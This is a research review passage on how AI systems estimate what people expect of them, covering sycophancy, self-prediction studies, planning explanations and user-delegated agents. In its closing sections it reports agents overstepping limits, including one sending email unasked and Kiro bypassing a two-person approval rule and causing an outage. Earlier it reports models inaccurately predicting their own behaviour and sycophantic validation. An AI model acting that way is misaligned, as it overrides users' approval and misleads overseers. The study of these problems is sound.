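A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative α weakens it. For the assumption that the user wants emotional support, each increase in α made the answers more validating. This held for all seven probes trained for that assumption. Strengthening the assumption that the user wants information made the answers less validating.

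Weakening the assumptions linked to sycophancy lowered an automatic measure of answer quality by about 10% at most, within the range of steering strengths tested. Steering with probes trained on sycophancy itself lowered it by more than half. Strengthening the assumption that the user wants objectivity unexpectedly made the answers vaguer, perhaps because the model took fewer definite positions. Steering had little effect on whether models corrected users' factual mistakes.

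These results suggest that a better estimate of what users want could improve a chatbot's behaviour. They don't prove that the model contains a separate assumption that controls its answers. As the researchers acknowledge, a probe may pick up features of the wording that happen to correlate with that assumption.

Cheng and colleagues think models make these assumptions because their training text mostly records people talking to people. Someone who writes to a friend that a headache is probably nothing usually wants reassurance. This explanation is plausible, but they did not compare models trained on different kinds of conversation. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which could produce the same pattern if people give higher ratings to answers that reassure them.

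The models' scores are first-order predictions because they estimate what the user wants. The researchers did not ask any model what the user expected an AI to do. A model might give validation a score of 0.83 and still correctly predict that 42% of people would expect information from it. The models were also older than those in the HopToM test, and included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models.

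### What people think motivates a model

People's expectations of AI and of humans also differed in an experiment on motivation. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to rate how motivated either a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do each of 15 tasks, drawn from a set of 60. The researchers compared these ratings with five language models' reports of their own motivation for each task, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Motivation" here refers only to these reports and to behaviour that goes with them, such as the models' tendency to choose tasks for which they had reported more motivation.

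The models' reports correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of humans and at 0.39 with what they expected of AI. People's expectations of humans and of AI were not significantly correlated (−0.13). For example, people expected humans to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and AI systems not to be, but the models reported high motivation to do so.

The egocentric baseline uses a model's own report to estimate what people expect of it. With a correlation of 0.39, this baseline would have accounted for only about 15% of the variation in people's ratings. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation was close to zero. The baseline might do worse on everyday requests, because the researchers chose tasks that covered the whole range of the models' reports, which tends to raise correlations.

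Some of the disagreement may be about ability. The researchers told the participants who rated humans to assume the person could do the task, so that differences in skill would matter less. People who rated AI systems may have given the animal shelter a low score because a chatbot cannot walk a dog.

Nahum and colleagues suggest that models learn what motivates humans from ordinary text and pick up people's expectations of AI in later stages of training. Cheng and colleagues explain sycophancy in a similar way, and neither explanation has been tested. The models did not have to predict anyone's ratings, so a low correlation doesn't show that they would have predicted them badly.

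### Assuming that people are too rational

A model's assumptions about people in general also affect its estimate of h. Liu, Geng and colleagues tested this with nearly 10,000 choices between gambles in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024). In a made-up example, someone can choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble has the higher expected value, at $6, but many people would take the $5.

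When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When asked what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o made predictions that were less rational and closer to what people had done.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from a choice to a preference. Participants in an earlier experiment had seen which set of objects someone picked and judged what that person liked. GPT-4o's judgements correlated with theirs at 0.97. People tend to interpret other people's choices as rational, even though people don't choose very rationally.

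An AI needs to infer both what an observer will conclude from its behaviour and what she will do next. Assuming rationality seems to help the AI interpret its behaviour as she would, but the same assumption can hurt its predictions of her actions, because those have to allow for her mistakes. The judgements that GPT-4o matched so well were about people, however, and observers may interpret an AI's choices differently.

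### Guessing games against people

Models have also played the game in which each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. In *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), five models from 2024 played against opponents like those in classic experiments. Most of the models chose lower numbers than human players had, and the researchers concluded that the models assumed their opponents were more sophisticated than people assume theirs to be. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes the models as playing "too smart" and often losing. The final version of the study included somewhat newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

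A player may choose a low number out of a high opinion of their opponents, or simply because they know the textbook solution is 0. But the models did not apply that solution consistently. Alekseenko and colleagues found that they failed to play 0 in the two-player version, where it can never lose because the lower number always wins.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, separated the two explanations better by changing only the description of the opponents. Of 28 models, 21 chose significantly lower numbers against AI models (typically 0) than against humans (typically 20). Kim calls this self-awareness, but a general belief that AI systems are good at games would be enough to explain most of the difference.

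A player who chooses 20 to hit the target must expect an average of about 30. Nagel's students averaged about 37, so the models would have slightly overestimated their reasoning. The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment averaged 29 when playing each other, and in a large group of such students 20 would be almost exactly right. Whether a model overestimates people in this game therefore depends on which people it plays against.

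Models differ from people in other experiments too. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models playing participants in business experiments showed many of the same biases as people but made decisions closer to the optimum. The review *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that models are often fairer and more cooperative than people. Excessive rationality can't fully explain these differences, since a purely selfish player would have little reason to be fair.

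More capable models may still have this problem. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites recent studies in which more capable models moved closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium and further from human behaviour. In its own experiments, models played a game in which players can contribute to a shared fund. People's contributions fell over the rounds, while the models' stayed level or rose. However, these models were choosing their own moves, and a model might predict people better than it imitates them.

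### How much direct evidence there is

In the closest thing to a direct test, Vafa and colleagues had GPT-4 predict when people would revise their expectations of a language model. Its predictions were better than chance, so they reflected something about how people form expectations of AI, but they were much worse than those of a BERT model trained on people's responses.

No published study seems to have asked a current model what people expect it to do and compared its answer with people's actual predictions. Much of the human data for this comparison already exists. He and colleagues collected predictions of GPT-4o's economic choices, and Nahum and colleagues collected ratings of what would motivate an AI. The instructions in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tell participants to guess the model's answer even if they think it is wrong, which separates their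 prediction from their own opinion. A current model could be asked to forecast any of these results, though the participants had older systems in mind.

Research on simulated survey participants gives some reason to think that models can partly predict what people expect of an AI. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two sets of studies in which researchers compared the effects models predicted with those in real experiments. The correlations were about 0.85 and 0.5, but the models overestimated the size of the effects. A model might therefore correctly predict that a video presenting AI as a companion makes people attribute more intentions to it, but exaggerate the change.

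In Barak and Costa-Gomes's guessing game experiment, students chose lower numbers against language models than against each other. A model that predicted this would choose a lower number when its human opponents knew they were playing an AI. Kim's prompts did not test this, because they told the models that their opponents were human but not whether those humans knew they were playing an AI.

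## Testing a second-order prediction

A direct test needs people's forecasts of an AI, the AI's estimate of those forecasts, and a record of what the AI then does. It could go as follows:

1. Choose situations in which the AI might act in several ways, including some where people are likely to be wrong about it.
2. Before anyone sees the AI act, ask people how likely it is to take each action. Pay them for accuracy, and make clear that the question is what it will do, not what it should do.
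3. Describe the same situations to the AI and ask what people answered, without showing it any of their answers. Separately, ask how often it will take each action itself.
4. Run the AI many times in each situation and count what it does.

People have to make their forecasts before the AI acts on its estimate, because its actions can change what they expect. The forecasts should also be new, because if a model was trained after He and colleagues published their results, its training data may include what people predicted about GPT-4o.

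The last step takes many runs. If an AI does something 90% of the time, the rate measured over 20 runs will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, and the rate over 100 runs by about 3.

Comparing ĥ with h measures second-order prediction, comparing the AI's self-prediction with its behaviour measures self-knowledge, and comparing h with the behaviour measures how well people know the AI. The outcome of an interaction is a poor substitute for these measures. In the game of working and shirking that Sohail and colleagues used, Gemini 2.0 Flash earned 14.2 points on average, and 22.4 when it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own, even though its predictions were right less than half the time.

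### An estimate that beats the baseline and still misleads

Suppose an AI does X 90% of the time, people expect it to do X 40% of the time, and the AI estimates that they expect 70%. Its error is 30 percentage points. If the AI knows its own behaviour, the egocentric baseline is 90%, which has an error of 50 points. So the AI has learned something about people, although its estimate is still far off.

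Now suppose the AI believes that it does X only 60% of the time. It concludes that people overestimate how often it does X by 0.1, when they underestimate it by 0.5. If it tried to correct them, it would tell them to expect X less often, and the estimates of anyone who believed the AI would become less accurate.

| | The AI knows it does X 90% of the time | The AI thinks it does X 60% of the time |
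|---|---|---|
| Its estimate of what people expect | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Error of that estimate | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Error of the egocentric baseline | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| What it concludes about people | They underestimate X by 0.2 | They overestimate X by 0.1 |
| The truth | They underestimate X by 0.5 | They underestimate X by 0.5 |

An AI that wants to correct people needs the gap between its behaviour and their expectation, and errors on both sides affect that gap:

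error in the gap = error in self-prediction − error in ĥ

Here the error in the gap is −0.3 − 0.3 = −0.6, so the AI estimates a gap of −0.1 instead of 0.5. Equal errors in the same direction would cancel out. If the AI thought it did X 60% of the time and that people expected 10%, it would be wrong about both rates but still correct people's expectations by the right amount.

The table also shows a problem with the baseline. When the AI is wrong about itself, the egocentric guess happens to be closer than the AI's considered estimate to people's real expectation. Testers should therefore calculate this baseline twice, once from the AI's self-prediction and once from its measured behaviour.

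### Other baselines

A second baseline is the same model's answer when asked what people would expect of a capable AI assistant in general. If this answer is as close to h as the model's answer about itself, the model's predictions capture something of people's view of AI but nothing of their view of this particular system. That may be enough for a new user, who knows little about the system, but it will fail for someone who has seen how the AI behaves, such as a person who has watched it block a doorway every morning.

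Without baselines, an accuracy figure can look much better than it is. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made "digital twins", which are language models that stand in for particular people, by giving a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins scored 0.748 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. But random answers scored 0.629, and the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734.

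Testers should also report both correlations and average errors. If an AI's estimates were 0.3 too high in every situation, they would correlate perfectly with people's expectations, but the AI could still be wrong every time about whether people overestimate or underestimate it.

The choice of test situations matters too, because people can make the right forecast for the wrong reason. Popowski (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, found that 8% of participants predicted an algorithm correctly at least 80% of the time with little or no understanding of its actual objective. An AI that assumed these participants understood the objective would look accurate until it was tested on a situation where their own beliefs about the algorithm led to a different forecast.

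### One person or the average person

People disagree about what an AI will do, and this limits how accurate a single estimate can be. Suppose the 40% in the example is an average, with half of the people expecting X 20% of the time and the other half 60%. An AI that estimated the average perfectly would still be off by 0.2 for everybody. In general,

average squared error = (ĥ − average expectation)² + variance of people's expectations

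The variance here is 0.04. An estimate of 0.7 scores 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, and the best single estimate scores 0.04. An AI can score below 0.04 only by giving different estimates for different people.

People are also inconsistent, so even a perfect model of someone would not always match their next answer. Testers can measure this inconsistency by asking the same people twice. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier study in which digital twins were 72% accurate, which was 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again.

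So far, language models seem much better at predicting a group's average answer than an individual's. Peng and colleagues compared twins with their human counterparts on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies and found an average correlation of only 0.20 between their answers. Twins with all 500 answers were no more accurate than twins with only 14 demographic facts, such as age and income, although they ranked people somewhat better (0.20 against 0.145).

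They calculated these correlations across people, one question at a time. Calculating them across questions, one person at a time, usually gives a higher figure, because a model can do well by predicting the popular answers. The same choice arises when testing second-order prediction. An AI might correctly predict that people expect it to be good at arithmetic and bad at jokes, without being able to predict which users expect what.

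In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave two models the profiles of 14,000 real respondents to a European survey and had the models answer 15 questions about attitudes. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the expected answer for someone with that profile, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the real person's answer. Real people's answers correlated at 0.44 with the expected answer, so the models' answers were more typical of each profile than the answers of the people who had it.

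If this carries over to expectations of AI, a model that knows its user is a retired teacher will estimate what retired teachers expect and be too confident in that estimate, so it has reason to watch what she does or ask her.

### Whether models can predict themselves

A wrong self-prediction can reverse a correction, so it matters how well models know their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this with hypothetical questions. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its answer would be if it were told to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". They then gave it the list in a separate conversation and checked its answer against the prediction. The model could not reason step by step before predicting.

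Without training, models did about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after it was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour.

The researchers also trained models to predict one another's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour better than the old (35.4% against 21.7%), although nobody had told it what had changed.

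These results suggest that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks. Researchers disagree about how it gets this information. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the model may be simulating its own answer, which wouldn't require monitoring its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another objection, that models predict similar models well and each model is most similar to itself. For second-order prediction, how the model gets the information matters less than whether its predictions are accurate, since the AI only needs an accurate number.

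A bigger problem is that the ability is narrow. The models that Binder and colleagues tested failed when a prediction depended on a long answer, such as the name of the protagonist in a story they would write. A model that can predict the second character of its answer may also be unable to predict how often it gives in to an insistent user.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested the second kind of knowledge in twelve model configurations from six companies, using nine sets of behavioural tests. In one set, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each school or university subject when the user disagreed. They then had the model predict these rates and calculated how well its predictions tracked the real differences between subjects.

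| What the researchers asked for | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction for capable AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
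| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The correlation of 0.04 is so low partly because some models flatly denied that they would give in. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, and a constant prediction counts as zero correlation. But these denials don't explain the rest of the table. When shown the exact questions, models predicted themselves no better than they predicted AI agents in general. Their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of 0.02. The newest models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not significantly better.

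When a high rate was harmful, models' predictions from a description were also 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This kind of error can lead an assistant to correct users' expectations in the wrong direction. Suppose an assistant gives in to 40% of objections but predicts that it gives in to 10%, and its users expect 25%. Even with a perfect estimate of their expectation, it would reassure them that it was firmer than they thought.

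Other evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations written by a different model did, even a stronger one. A model's explanations may therefore contain some information about how it decides a particular case, even if the model is poor at describing its general habits.

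Training experiments support this distinction. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training on Llama 3.3 70B and raised its accuracy at predicting single answers from 46% to 74%. The correlation between its predictions and its general tendencies barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Training on the tendencies themselves worked better, raising the correlation for Llama's tendency to say yes, for example, from 0.46 to 0.93, but the gains were narrow in scope.

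However, the training also changed the behaviour. Llama's measured tendency shifted by 0.27, and the tendencies of three other models shifted by 0.04 to 0.12. A model trained on a record of its behaviour may therefore partly describe how it behaved before the training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Forecasters face a similar problem when publishing a forecast changes the result. Developers can measure the behaviour again after training and repeat the process, which should work best for models whose behaviour shifts little.

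It may be easier not to rely on self-prediction. When an AI faces a particular decision, it can often run itself several times on the same situation and count the results. Similar situations are a poor substitute. Blandfort and Pawar found that behaviour in artificial scenarios written from the same description correlated at only 0.14 with the behaviour they wanted to predict. Another option is a separate forecaster. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes models trained to read one example of another model's reasoning and predict, among other things, whether that model would give the same answer again. The trained models predicted better than strong models that read the same reasoning without such training.

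### Replacing the people

Using language models to simulate the human forecasters would undermine the test, though it would save time because collecting forecasts from people is the slowest part. If the simulated forecasters and the AI are wrong about human expectations in the same way, ĥ will match the simulated h and the AI will get a high score.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* includes a fairly direct test of second-order prediction. A language model stood in for people who were predicting GPT-4's yes-or-no answers. It made the same prediction as the real participants about 60% of the time, whether or not the participants had seen GPT-4's explanations. This is a poor result, since random guessing would have matched 50% of the time. The figure is rough because there were 28 participants, but comparing the model's predictions with people's is the right way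 to test second-order prediction.

In surveys on other subjects, simulated people vary too little, and asking again adds little variation. Suchecki and Florès found that repeated answers for the same profile varied only 12% as much as real people's answers did after accounting for their profiles. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) looked at whole sets of answers to two American surveys. All six models left real respondents without a close simulated match, even where the totals for each question looked right. A tester who used such a sample would underestimate how much people disagree and so set the wrong ceiling.

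Models also exaggerate the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with American and international surveys. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers. None of the models predicted individuals' answers better than a simple table of the most common answer for each demographic group, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

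The results also depend on how researchers ask. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports that simulated people's answers vary systematically between wordings that mean the same thing, and *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found significant differences between methods of getting a model to choose an answer. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) warns that researchers with this many choices could arrive at almost any result. Human surveys are sensitive to wording too, but repeating one until it gives the desired answer costs much more than rerunning a simulation.

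Asking models for probabilities instead of a single answer does seem to help. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also had models give a probability for each possible answer from a person with a given profile. On the American survey, this brought the totals close to the real ones, with a divergence of about 0.01 to 0.02 (0 means identical), compared with 0.06 to 0.09 for single answers. An AI estimating h should probably give a probability for each expectation a user might have.

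Even the average answer of Peng's digital twins was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. Peng and colleagues note that the average of about ten real people would be roughly as close, so a tester who can survey a hundred people has little reason to simulate them.

### When expectations change

A test measures what people expect on the day it is run. To know how long the result will stay valid, testers need to know how expectations change with experience.

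In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each answer, they learned whether it was right, then reported how accurate they expected the AI to be. On average, they changed their expectations by about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. Suppose someone expects 80% accuracy and gives this belief the weight of ten past observations. After the AI makes one mistake, she should expect 8/11, or 73%, but if she changed her expectation by only half as much, she would expect 76%.

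Few people changed their expectations by the average amount. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67% of the reported expectations did not change after feedback. When people did change their answers, they changed them by about the amount Bayes' rule gives. So after one mistake, we should expect many people to stay at 80% and some to drop to about 73%, with few at 76%. An AI that assumed everyone learns at half speed would predict the average correctly but be wrong about nearly every individual.

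However, a person who gives the same answer again may have changed her mind slightly and rounded to the same number, or may have grown tired of the question, as Biswas and colleagues point out. People were more likely to change their answers when the feedback was further from what they expected. Testers could ask some participants only once, at different stages, to find out how much of the stability comes from repeating the question.

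Longer experience can move people in opposite directions. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed staff at an American state transport department who used an AI tool for eight weeks. Of those who started out cautiously positive, 13% became enthusiasts and 11% became sceptics. These changes would almost cancel out in an average.

Experience does not always make people's expectations more accurate. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 people read a chatbot's instructions and rated six of its traits, such as empathy, then rated them again after talking to it for ten minutes. On a scale from −1 to 1, their typical error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for an ordinary assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a role-playing character. People who never saw the chatbot's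 scores also became more confident that they could predict it.

The researchers took the correct answers from the chatbot's internal activations rather than its replies. One participant gave a chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. Its replies did read as supportive, but its internal score for empathy was negative throughout. Her rating may have been accurate for the replies, which were all she would ever see. A test should therefore compare people's forecasts with what the AI does.

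Updates are harder to handle because they change the AI's behaviour at once, while people's expectations may take weeks to catch up. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) notes that users typically have no record of what an update changed. Some notice the change anyway, like the man who felt that OpenAI had "lobotomized" the companion he had spent months building. But research cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) found that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse.

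Suppose an update lowers the rate at which an AI does X from 90% to 50%, while a regular user still expects 85%. The AI's old estimate of her expectation is still correct. But if the AI also still predicts that it will do X 90% of the time, it will think she slightly underestimates the rate, when she now overestimates it by 35 percentage points. Developers should therefore measure the AI's behaviour again at every release, and keep asking users over the following weeks what they expect.

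## Choosing what to do when plan and expectation differ

If an AI can estimate what someone expects, it can check whether its plan will surprise her before it acts. Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicine to a ward. The shortest route goes through a corridor that builders closed last week and reopened this morning. The nurse on duty hasn't heard that it is open, so she expects the robot to go the long way round. The robot has five options:

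- conform, by going the long way round
- signal its plan early, for example by moving to the corridor's side of the hall well before the turning
- explain that the corridor is open again
- ask the nurse which way she expects it to go
- proceed through the corridor without telling her

Planning researchers compare such options using two models of the task. Each model lists the starting facts, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The robot plans with its own model, M_R. It also keeps an estimate, M_h, of the model the person thinks the robot is using, and predicts that she expects the lowest-cost plan in M_h. The costs in this example are made up.

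| Plan | Cost in the robot's model | Cost in the nurse's model | Cost in her model once she knows the corridor is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the corridor | 12 | Impossible | 12 |
| The long way round | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, add up three costs, each of which can have its own weight:

total cost = plan cost + cost of explaining + cost of any surprise that remains

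Suppose an explanation adds a penalty of 3, counting the nurse's time as well as the robot's. Conforming has a total penalty of 20, and explaining has a total of 12 + 3 = 15. Silence has a penalty of 12 plus whatever the surprise adds, so it is better than explaining only if the surprise adds less than 3. That may be true if the nurse just looks up for a moment, but not if she leaves a patient to fetch a robot she thinks is stuck.

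An early signal could lower the total further. If crossing the hall adds 1 to the route and the remaining surprise adds 1, the total is 14. But the signal shows the nurse only where the robot is going, and she may still think it is making a mistake. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that a robot could also commit to doing certain things in a certain order, which makes the rest of its behaviour easier to predict.

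Conforming doesn't correct the nurse's belief, so the extra 8 recurs on every trip. Ten trips would total 200, compared with 123 if the robot explains once and she remembers. Proceeding silently might also correct her, because she may see the robot come out at the other end.

Sometimes an AI should do what people expect rather than explain why it did something else. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot that has to darken a room that is too bright. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and breaking them might be easiest for a robot that has trouble moving around. If the robot explained this, people would understand the plan and still object to it. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the robot's plan gets further from the one people expect. The penalty helps here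 because people's expectations reflect the value of light bulbs, which the robot's own objective leaves out.

### Searching for the smallest correction

Model reconciliation is a method for deciding what to explain. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in M. A set of corrections E fully explains π if

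C(π, M_h + E) = C*(M_h + E)

Once she accepts the corrections, no other plan looks better to her. To find the smallest set of corrections that achieves this, a program starts from M_h and checks whether the robot's plan is already among the best. If it isn't, the program tries each single correction, then each pair, and so on until a set works.

Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To move a block, it picks the block up, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the risk thinks that tucking is a wasted step. Her model differs from the robot's in three ways, because she doesn't know that:

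- driving requires a tucked arm
- driving requires a lowered torso
- tucking the arm also lowers the torso

The smallest explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. If she learned only that driving requires a lowered torso, she would expect the robot to crouch instead of tucking its arm. If she learned only that tucking the arm lowers the torso, she would still see no reason for the robot to do it.

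This explanation can stop working if she later learns that driving requires a lowered torso. She thinks tucking affects only the arm, so the plan would look wrong to her again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. The robot would make its explanation monotonic by adding that tucking lowers the torso. The shortest explanation may therefore be a poor choice for someone who will work with the robot for months.

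Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, have the robot choose its plan and its explanation together. It minimises

number of corrections + α · (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan)

With a low α, the robot accepts a worse plan to avoid explaining, while with a high α it takes its best plan and explains whatever it has to. It can also combine the two. For example, a robot with new software could reveal a few of its new abilities and otherwise keep to its old behaviour while the user learns what has changed.

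An AI may be unable to do exactly what people expect. In one rescue example, a commander expects a robot to take a path that rubble has blocked. The robot can clear a different path and explain one change to the map, or it can take its best route, through a gap left by a collapsed wall, and explain three changes.

The search can be slow. With ten differences between the models, there are 1,024 possible sets of corrections, and the program may have to solve a new planning problem for each. On six test problems, the search took between 1 and 45 seconds when the models differed in two ways, and between 53 seconds and an hour and a half when they differed in ten.

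### How people responded to the explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation - An Empirical Study*, first studied how people explain plans. They asked 22 people to convince a teammate with an outdated map that a route was correct and the best available, by marking changes on the teammate's map. The 12 given no other instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other 10, who were also told to use as little information as they could, mostly gave the smallest sufficient correction. People can evidently produce minimal explanations, but they don't seem to prefer them when explaining takes little effort.

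Another 27 people then played the commander and judged a robot's routes on 12 maps. They earned 50 points for correctly judging whether a route was the best one, lost 20 for a wrong answer, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. People who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly, but the researchers reported accuracy only for them, so we don't know how well the same people would have done without one.

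| Robot's plan | Average number of corrections | Average plan cost |
|---|---|---|
| Its best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| A compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| The plan the person expected | 0 | 16 |

With these averages, the compromise gives the lowest total when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5. Below that range the robot should conform, and above it the robot should follow its best plan and explain. This is only a rough guide, because the averages come from different sets of maps.

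People asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot took the route that was best on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the difficulty of finding the best route by eye. Conforming to expectations therefore saves less explaining than the theory predicts, because the theory assumes that people plan as well as the computer does. The exact proportion is uncertain because the paper reports 382 cases in which a plan needed explaining, but 27 people with 12 maps each could have produced only 324 cases.

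Some participants asked for explanations often and others rarely, with few in between, so the best α probably depends on the person. The content of an explanation matters too. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* notes that a plan can have several equally small explanations, and that people value them differently.

### When the AI isn't sure what she believes

So far, the robot has known the person's model. But the nurse may already have heard about the corridor, in which case the long route would surprise her. Suppose that a surprise has a penalty of 10, a question has a penalty of 1, and an explanation still has a penalty of 3 and removes the surprise. The table gives the average total penalty for each option, depending on how likely she is to expect the long route.

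| Option | 10% likely | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed silently | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| Ask, then explain only if necessary | 13.3 | 14.5 | 15.7 |
| Explain without asking | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Conform | 29 | 25 | 21 |

The robot does best to stay silent at 10%, ask at 50% and explain at 90%. It loses more by underestimating the probability than by overestimating it. If it believes 10% when the truth is 90%, it says nothing and loses 6, whereas if it believes 90% when the truth is 10%, it gives an unnecessary explanation and loses 2.

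A robot can also choose an explanation that works for every model the person might plausibly have, as *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest finding a short explanation that depends on a few assumptions about the person's beliefs, then asking her whether those assumptions are right. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes that a language model keep an organised record of what the user has said she understands or finds confusing.

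In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026), the user of a wheelchair-mounted robot arm starts the conversation, for example by asking why the arm can't grasp a cup. A language model compares the question with the robot's lists of objects and possible actions, and looks for the mismatch that explains the question. The robot doesn't need a complete model of the user, because her question shows what she expected.

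They tested the system on 40 situations, three times each. It always correctly explained that the robot had not located an object, but it correctly explained why an action was unavailable only 79% of the time. Some errors came from product names in the robot's database. It listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA name, for example, and the language model sometimes mistook the cabinet for a bag. A dictionary of such names raised the 79% to 92%. The researchers have not yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

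The user can also correct the robot. If the robot refuses to open a drawer because it believes the drawer is already open, she can reply that the drawer is closed, and the robot changes its model. Chakraborti's method has no such step, because every correction moves the person's model towards the robot's. If the builders had closed the corridor again since the robot last checked, a convincing explanation would leave the nurse wrongly believing, like the robot, that it was open.

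### Agents that act on a user's behalf

Surprises can be more serious when an AI agent sends messages or changes files for someone. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without asking, and all 20 students commented on this. When students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first, on a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.65 for the email task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the others. Afterwards, 15 of the 20 wanted better previews of the agent's actions and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts.

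The researchers call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that users accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without their approval. Quality may still have contributed to the reaction, since students rated the email task less successful than the others (3.70, compared with at least 4.30).

The email can't have been a complete surprise, because the task was to draft and send it. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought the agent should have paused for a review. Students rated how well they understood, before the agent acted, what it would do, and these ratings did not differ significantly between tasks. People can evidently expect an action and still want a chance to stop it, which an agent would miss if it only compared its plan with their expectations.

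*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported incidents. In 261 of them, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. For instance, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs and discovered it had bought a dozen for about $31. In 44 incidents, permission a user gave for one purpose spread to other purposes over time. Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a service offline for about 13 hours.

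These counts describe what people reported, not how often agents fail. In 170 of the 261 incidents, the user was involved at every step. In one of these, an image generator lightened a student's skin after she asked for a more professional headshot. Agents can therefore exceed a request even when the user directs them closely.

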